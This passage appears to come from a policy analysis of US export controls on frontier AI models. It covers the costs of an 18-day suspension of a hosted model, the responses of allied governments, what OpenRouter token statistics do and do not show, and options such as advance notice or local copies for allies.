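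Limits on computing power restrict large-scale use much more than a single attack. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with the hosted models it matched. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. No plausible limit on chips would stop someone from renting that little computing power. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models able to run on home computers matched the frontier within a year.

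Governments can also pressure the large companies that host open-weight models. After K3 came out, the Trump administration was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the White House backed open-weight models and legitimate distillation while accusing Moonshot of copying. Mozilla wrote that by September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

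A ban on American hosting would probably have a large effect on ordinary businesses, which want a reliable service and an enforceable contract, but less effect on a foreign intelligence agency with its own computers. Preventing American companies from publishing weights would not solve the problem either, because the best open-weight model is Chinese and about three months ahead of Amazon's.

### The switch and the filter

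Hosting makes it easier to cut off everyone, as the June shutdown showed, though a student model keeps whatever it has already learned. How easily a host can exclude selected people depends largely on how they got access. A host that approves each customer can investigate them beforehand, while one that lets anyone sign up has to find a few unwanted users among millions. A host can therefore screen users well if it keeps the group small, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This gives a government that wants selective control a reason to discourage public releases, even though everyone outside the group then goes without the model, including people with ordinary work to do.

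Substitutes limit how long either method can work. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on June 9, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 148 days later, on November 4. If the government had kept Mythos 5 offline until then, it could have withheld this level of cyber skill for almost five months from people without access to another hosted model. That might be long enough for a bank to repair its most important systems. After November 4, keeping Mythos 5 offline would have denied the bank a tool for those repairs while attackers could download one about as good.

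## What controls cost and how customers respond

Keeping Mythos 5 offline for longer would also have cost Anthropic business. Economists have measured such losses for American exporters of chips, machinery and electronics, but the evidence for AI models is much more limited. It comes from one 18-day suspension, and few of the figures people cite about its aftermath measure what customers did.

### Losses at American suppliers

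BIS keeps public lists of foreign organisations that it considers risky. American companies need a licence to supply certain goods to those on the strictest list, and BIS usually refuses it. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines what happened to American suppliers when BIS added one of their Chinese customers to one of these lists.

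The researchers first looked at share prices, using 250 listings between 2010 and 2022 that affected 156 suppliers. In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% more than movements in the wider market would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, which the researchers multiplied by 156 to get a total of about $130 billion. The average firm must have been worth about $34 billion, so a few very large companies may account for much of the total. The total also reflects investors' expectations in the first few weeks rather than lost sales.

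The firms' accounts are better evidence of what they lost. The researchers compared affected suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no listed customer. In the three years after a listing, affected suppliers' revenue was 8.6% lower than expected from this comparison, and they employed 6.6% fewer people. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Banks cut term loans to these firms and charged them higher interest, but did not change their credit lines. The firms' capital spending did not change significantly.

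The comparison accounts well for the 2018 and 2019 tariffs, which hit both groups, but it may overstate the harm. If a customer was listed several times, the researchers normally included the supplier only when the first listing was also the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. This removed 17 of the 156 suppliers, though the results were similar, if less precise, with all of them included. Firms in the comparison group may also have gained some of what the affected firms lost.

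Those gains were possible because affected suppliers dropped Chinese customers who weren't on any list. Compared with similar firms, they ended 50–75% more of these relationships and started 60–68% fewer new ones in China. Adobe's plan for Venezuela was an extreme form of the same caution. The suppliers didn't replace the lost business at home or in allied countries within three years, but the listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers.

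Basker and Kamal (2026), in *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, used US Census Bureau data to study the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia and found similar side effects. Affected American firms also exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Because the two studies use different data and different target countries, together they make a good case that controls cost exporters more than the forbidden sales.

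### Evidence of small costs and of gains

Studies of innovation have so far found little sign that lost sales are weakening the research that keeps American companies ahead, though that could eventually happen. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared research spending at 30 large chip companies in the two years before and after new controls. After the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30%. After the rules of October 2022, affected companies raised it by 68% and the others by 27%.

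The controls almost certainly didn't cause that difference. The 2022 rules restricted chips for AI data centres, and demand for these was growing much faster than demand for other chips. The companies might have spent even more if they could also have sold freely to China. *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity* (Compton, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, used a more formal comparison and also found no significant effect on research spending. These findings are consistent with the New York Fed study, in which investment also held up while profits and jobs fell, because a company can protect its research budget for a few years by cutting elsewhere.

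Controls that several countries share may even increase trade among them. Fan, Handley and Limão (2026) found that between 1965 and 2010, joint members of multilateral control regimes traded considerably more with each other, an increase about as large as economists find for preferential trade agreements. One plausible reason is that companies can sell sensitive goods more freely to a country that will stop the goods from being passed on. But allies join the same regimes and trade with each other for many other reasons, which are hard to separate from the effect of membership.

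Controls that one country imposes alone seem to work differently. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, uses monthly trade figures from 2017 to August 2024. It finds that American controls cut American chip exports to China by 21%. They had no significant effect on American exports of chipmaking equipment, but other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year, and those from the European Union more than doubled. Some of this was probably stockpiling, which also appears in ASML's accounts, so the increase may not last.

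A reply to one of the New York Fed study's authors in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* makes a common defence of controls. It concedes that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, effective controls must also block foreign sources. This standard is sensible, and Washington could try to meet it for chipmaking equipment by persuading the Netherlands and Japan to impose similar controls. It can hardly do so for AI models, because the main foreign source is China and anyone can download the best Chinese models.

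The largest estimates of harm come from models of hypothetical scenarios. ITIF, a Washington think tank, predicted in 2025 that a complete break between the United States and China in semiconductors would eliminate almost 500,000 jobs in industries that depend on American chips. Controls so far have fallen far short of a complete break.

### What the suspension cost Anthropic

Neither set of studies is much help in estimating what a hosted model's developer would lose. In the New York Fed study, an average of only 9.4% of an affected supplier's customers were Chinese, while Anthropic lost every user of its best model at once. However, those users could switch to Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't cover, and Anthropic could run those models on the computers that had run Fable 5. By contrast, a supplier that loses Huawei as a customer may have no other buyer for a component it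 designed for Huawei.

The greater danger was that investors would stop trusting a product that officials could switch off. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that the order had lowered the chance of Anthropic going public by May 21, 2027, from 88% to 78%, mainly because Anthropic would have to describe the new risk to regulators and investors, which could cause delays. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial share offering ever. The stock market valued the company at about $1.75 trillion that day. The suspension didn't scare off most investors, though they might have paid more without it.

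### What allied governments asked for

G7 leaders met in France three days after the shutdown, and they mostly wanted access restored. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three unnamed diplomats who described a possible exemption from the ban for a limited number of countries or companies. Delegates discussed it mainly with Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The next day the leaders promised closer cooperation on AI, according to *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (B.T., 2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europeans and Americans shared an interest in being able to use the best models safely.

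Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for "unhindered access to AI" and for countries to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Unhindered access to American models would reduce the need to diversify, but a country that doubts it will get such access has good reason to seek both.

Before the NATO summit in Ankara on July 7 and 8, European allies were still asking for access to models that could help defend their networks, while some worked on their own military AI. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, as saying that "NATO needs to adapt accordingly" to AI's effect on security threats. Stanciuc expected the official programme to barely mention who gets access. By then Washington had lifted the controls on Fable 5, so allies had less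 reason to argue about them in public.

### Announcements, spending and switching

Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) described the shutdown as another boost for Europe's campaign for technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. The campaign was already well under way when the European Commission presented a technological sovereignty package, including plans to support European AI, in early June, more than a week before Lutnick's letter. The Commission had been working towards a law on cloud computing and AI since at least April 2025, when it set a goal of tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Canada had also announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies.

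A Commission proposal has no effect until the European Parliament and the member states approve it, and even then it may take years to affect what anyone buys. The sums are also modest. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, whereas Anthropic raised about $81 billion in a single day by selling shares. Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, describes the gap Europe would have to close as a "$2tn revenue chasm".

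Actual purchases are smaller still. In October 2025 the Commission opened a tender worth up to €180 million over six years for cloud services that meet its sovereignty criteria. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has replaced Microsoft's office programs with open-source ones on most of its administration's computers. In December 2025 it expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, after a one-off investment of €9 million. The new programs handle tasks such as writing letters about as well as the old ones, but a bank that uses Mythos to look for flaws in its software has no European replacement that is nearly as good.

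| Response | What it amounts to | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion fund for AI data centres | Announced funding | February 2025 |
| Sovereign cloud tender, up to €180 million | Purchase | October 2025 |
| Schleswig-Holstein's move away from Microsoft Office | Switching | Largely complete by December 2025 |
| Commission's technological sovereignty package | Proposals | Early June 2026, before the order |
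| Canada's plan for an alternative | Announcement | Early June 2026, before the order |
| G7 "trusted partners" scheme | Talks | June 2026, after the order |
| EU request for guaranteed access | Request, not granted | Summer 2026, after the order |

The purchase and the switching in the table predate the order, so it can't have caused them. The order may still have made the Commission's proposals easier to pass or fund, but any such effect would show up only in later budgets and contracts.

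Surveys are also weak evidence that customers will leave, because expressing concern about dependence is easier than replacing a supplier. In 2025 the German industry association Bitkom surveyed 604 companies with at least 20 employees. 78% considered Germany too dependent on American cloud providers, and half of the cloud users said American policy was forcing them to rethink their cloud strategy. The research firm Gartner surveyed 241 technology executives in Western Europe that year, and 61% said geopolitics would increase their reliance on local or regional cloud providers. Companies can rethink their strategy or rely more on local providers and still keep their American supplier.

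Revenue figures suggest that such concerns have rarely led companies to switch providers. Synergy Research Group reported in July 2025 that European providers' share of the European cloud market had stayed at about 15% since 2022, although European politicians had been calling for cloud sovereignty for years. That figure is too early to show what the surveyed companies did next, and the surveys took place a year before Fable 5 went offline.

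### What the usage figures measure

The usual evidence that customers are moving to Chinese models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. It counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and publishes weekly rankings.

The Chinese lead began before the June order. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported in February that Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter for the first time. Chinese models processed 4.12 trillion tokens in the week of February 9–15, compared with 2.94 trillion for American models, according to Deep News' *China's AI Token Usage Surpasses US for the First Time*. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported on November 23 that Chinese models had led for 30 weeks in a row. That run must have begun in the week ending May 3, nearly six weeks before the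 order.

The size of the Chinese models' lead is less certain than headlines suggest. In the week ending November 22, six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones processed 19 trillion. Models outside the top nine processed the remaining 80 trillion or so of the platform's 210 trillion. Even if all of those models had been American, the Chinese ones would still have led by 111 trillion to 99 trillion. For the week ending September 13, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 61 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 22 trillion for American ones, out of a total of 127 trillion. If the other 44 trillion had all gone to American models, they would have led by 66 trillion to 61 trillion.

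OpenRouter's users are also a narrow and unusual group. As Yicai Global points out, its figures leave out everyone who uses a developer's own API, a large cloud company, a consumer app or a copy on their own machines. They exclude a bank that buys Claude through Amazon and a laboratory that runs a downloaded Chinese model. The rankings sort models by where their developers are based, so they don't show whether users in Europe or Canada left American companies. Total traffic on the platform was also 29 times as large in November 2026 as a year earlier, so the Chinese share could have risen because new users arrived, even if no existing customers switched.

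Tokens are a poor measure of value. About 90% of the traffic to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash in September came from "cache reads", which reuse text the model has already processed and cost about 0.6 cents per million tokens. Sinolytics, a consultancy that specialises in China, attributes one weekly jump in traffic of about 150% to free offers from Tencent and Nvidia. It also found that answers from Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 89 times as much per token as those from DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

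American companies look much stronger when measured by customer spending than by token use. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of its customers' spending. On average, customers were therefore paying about seven times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for all others. They would be unlikely to do this if they thought the cheaper models were just as good for the work.

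There are some signs that customers' interest in Chinese models grew around the time of the order. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported on June 23 that the shutdown had created an opening for Chinese developers abroad. Xiong Wei, an analyst at the bank UBS, told Yicai that some of the world's leading technology companies had begun to consider using Chinese open models, and that the trend had accelerated from May to June. That period began before the order, and Chinese models were also getting better and cheaper during it. The order may have contributed, but these reports aren't enough to tell by how much.

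A better test would compare Anthropic's foreign customers with its American ones after July 1. Both groups lost Fable 5 for the same 18 days, but foreign customers had more reason to fear another order. If they moved more of their spending elsewhere than similar American customers did, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much the order reduced their trust. Anthropic and the cloud companies that sell its models have the records to make this comparison.

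### Diversifying without leaving

Critics of the order argue that it will push customers to other suppliers. Others reply that foreign customers have no alternative. In June, Fortune (2026) considered whether these customers would drift towards models from their own countries, and noted that China had its own but Europe had "no real answer". Yicai Global reported in September that no Chinese developer ranked among the top five for capability. As long as the best model is American, customers who need the best must accept the risk of losing access to it.

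That reply is right about the hardest tasks, but most customers also have easier ones. The programmer in Toronto could probably find the fault in her payroll program with a model several months behind the best. If her employer sends 80% of its requests to a Chinese model and the hardest 20% to an American one, it still depends on the United States for that work, but a shutdown would interrupt much less of its business. It might still spend most of its AI budget on the American model because that model costs so much more. American revenue can therefore stay high while American leverage declines, and a government that looks only at revenue would be late to notice the decline.

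This kind of diversification is also cheap. The firm can keep an account with a second provider and occasionally test that its software works with that provider's model. It doesn't need to wait for Europe to build a rival to Anthropic. Washington would find it hard to switch off a Chinese model running on a European company's computers, which is why Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks such models may prove irresistible. Customers would have to consider what the Chinese developer might have built into the model, but they wouldn't have to worry about Beijing cutting off their copy.

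### Could Washington bind itself?

Reiners thinks European fears of a deliberate cut-off are exaggerated, since the United States can put pressure on allies in ways that do less damage to its own companies. Reiners sees a guarantee of access as the remedy. Clayton and colleagues' model supports the idea, because in it a dominant country keeps more of its power if it can commit to using less of it. But the EU has already asked for such a guarantee and didn't get even an informal promise. When it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June, guaranteed access was the main request of Roberto Viola, the senior official who went to Washington to sign the declaration.

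A promise of advance notice would be easier to give and might be worth nearly as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a European company loses €100,000 for each day without a model, needs ten days to switch to an adequate substitute, and puts the chance of an 18-day cut-off at 10% a year. Without notice, a cut-off would cost it €1 million, so its expected loss is €100,000 a year. With 30 days' notice, it could switch beforehand and avoid nearly all of that loss. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the US government will keep its promise, the promise is worth about €50,000 a year. Notice would help a bank that needs Mythos's specific capabilities much less, because there may be no substitute.

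A notice period could also defeat the purpose of a control. If officials had announced on June 12 that Fable 5 would go offline in a month, anyone who knew how to get past its safeguards would have had a month to use it. The government could avoid this by suspending public access at once and promising notice only to named organisations, such as allied governments, hospitals and power companies. The June 26 letter showed that officials could exempt organisations by name.

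Making the promise believable is much harder. When Lutnick relaxed the controls in June, he reserved the right to change the list of exempt organisations at any time, and any administration can withdraw a promise that exists only in a letter. The EU received informal assurances that joining Pax Silica would not oblige it to copy American chip controls, including those on equipment from ASML. The administration may have meant what it said, but its assurances don't bind Congress. Less than six months later, both chambers had put the MATCH Act into their drafts of the defence bill. The act would impose similar chip controls on allies' companies if their governments did not.

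Congress could bind the administration by law, as it has before. After President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, American farmers complained that foreign buyers would no longer trust them. In 1982 Congress barred presidents from blocking farm exports under existing contracts if delivery was due within 270 days. A similar law could protect existing contracts for AI services in allied countries. But the grain law has an exception for national emergencies, and presidents have declared dozens of those since. A law on AI would need some exception for a truly dangerous model, and the official who wanted to cut off access would probably decide whether it applied.

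Court review would help only if Congress let customers challenge export orders under the usual rules and judges could act faster than they normally do. Compensation might be more effective. If the government had to pay allied hospitals for every day it cut them off without notice, officials would have a reason to keep cut-offs short, and the hospitals would receive some money even when the government broke its promise.

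The strongest guarantee would be a copy of the model on the ally's own computers. The Pentagon had this guarantee in its dispute with Anthropic, because the company couldn't access models it had installed on the Pentagon's systems. An ally with such a copy wouldn't have to trust Washington, at least until the model was out of date. But each copy would be another place to steal the weights from, and the United States couldn't take it back if relations worsened. Washington might accept those risks for a few close allies' defence agencies. It is unlikely to accept them for ordinary businesses, which would have to rely on a promise of notice and keep a second supplier ready in case Washington broke that promise.
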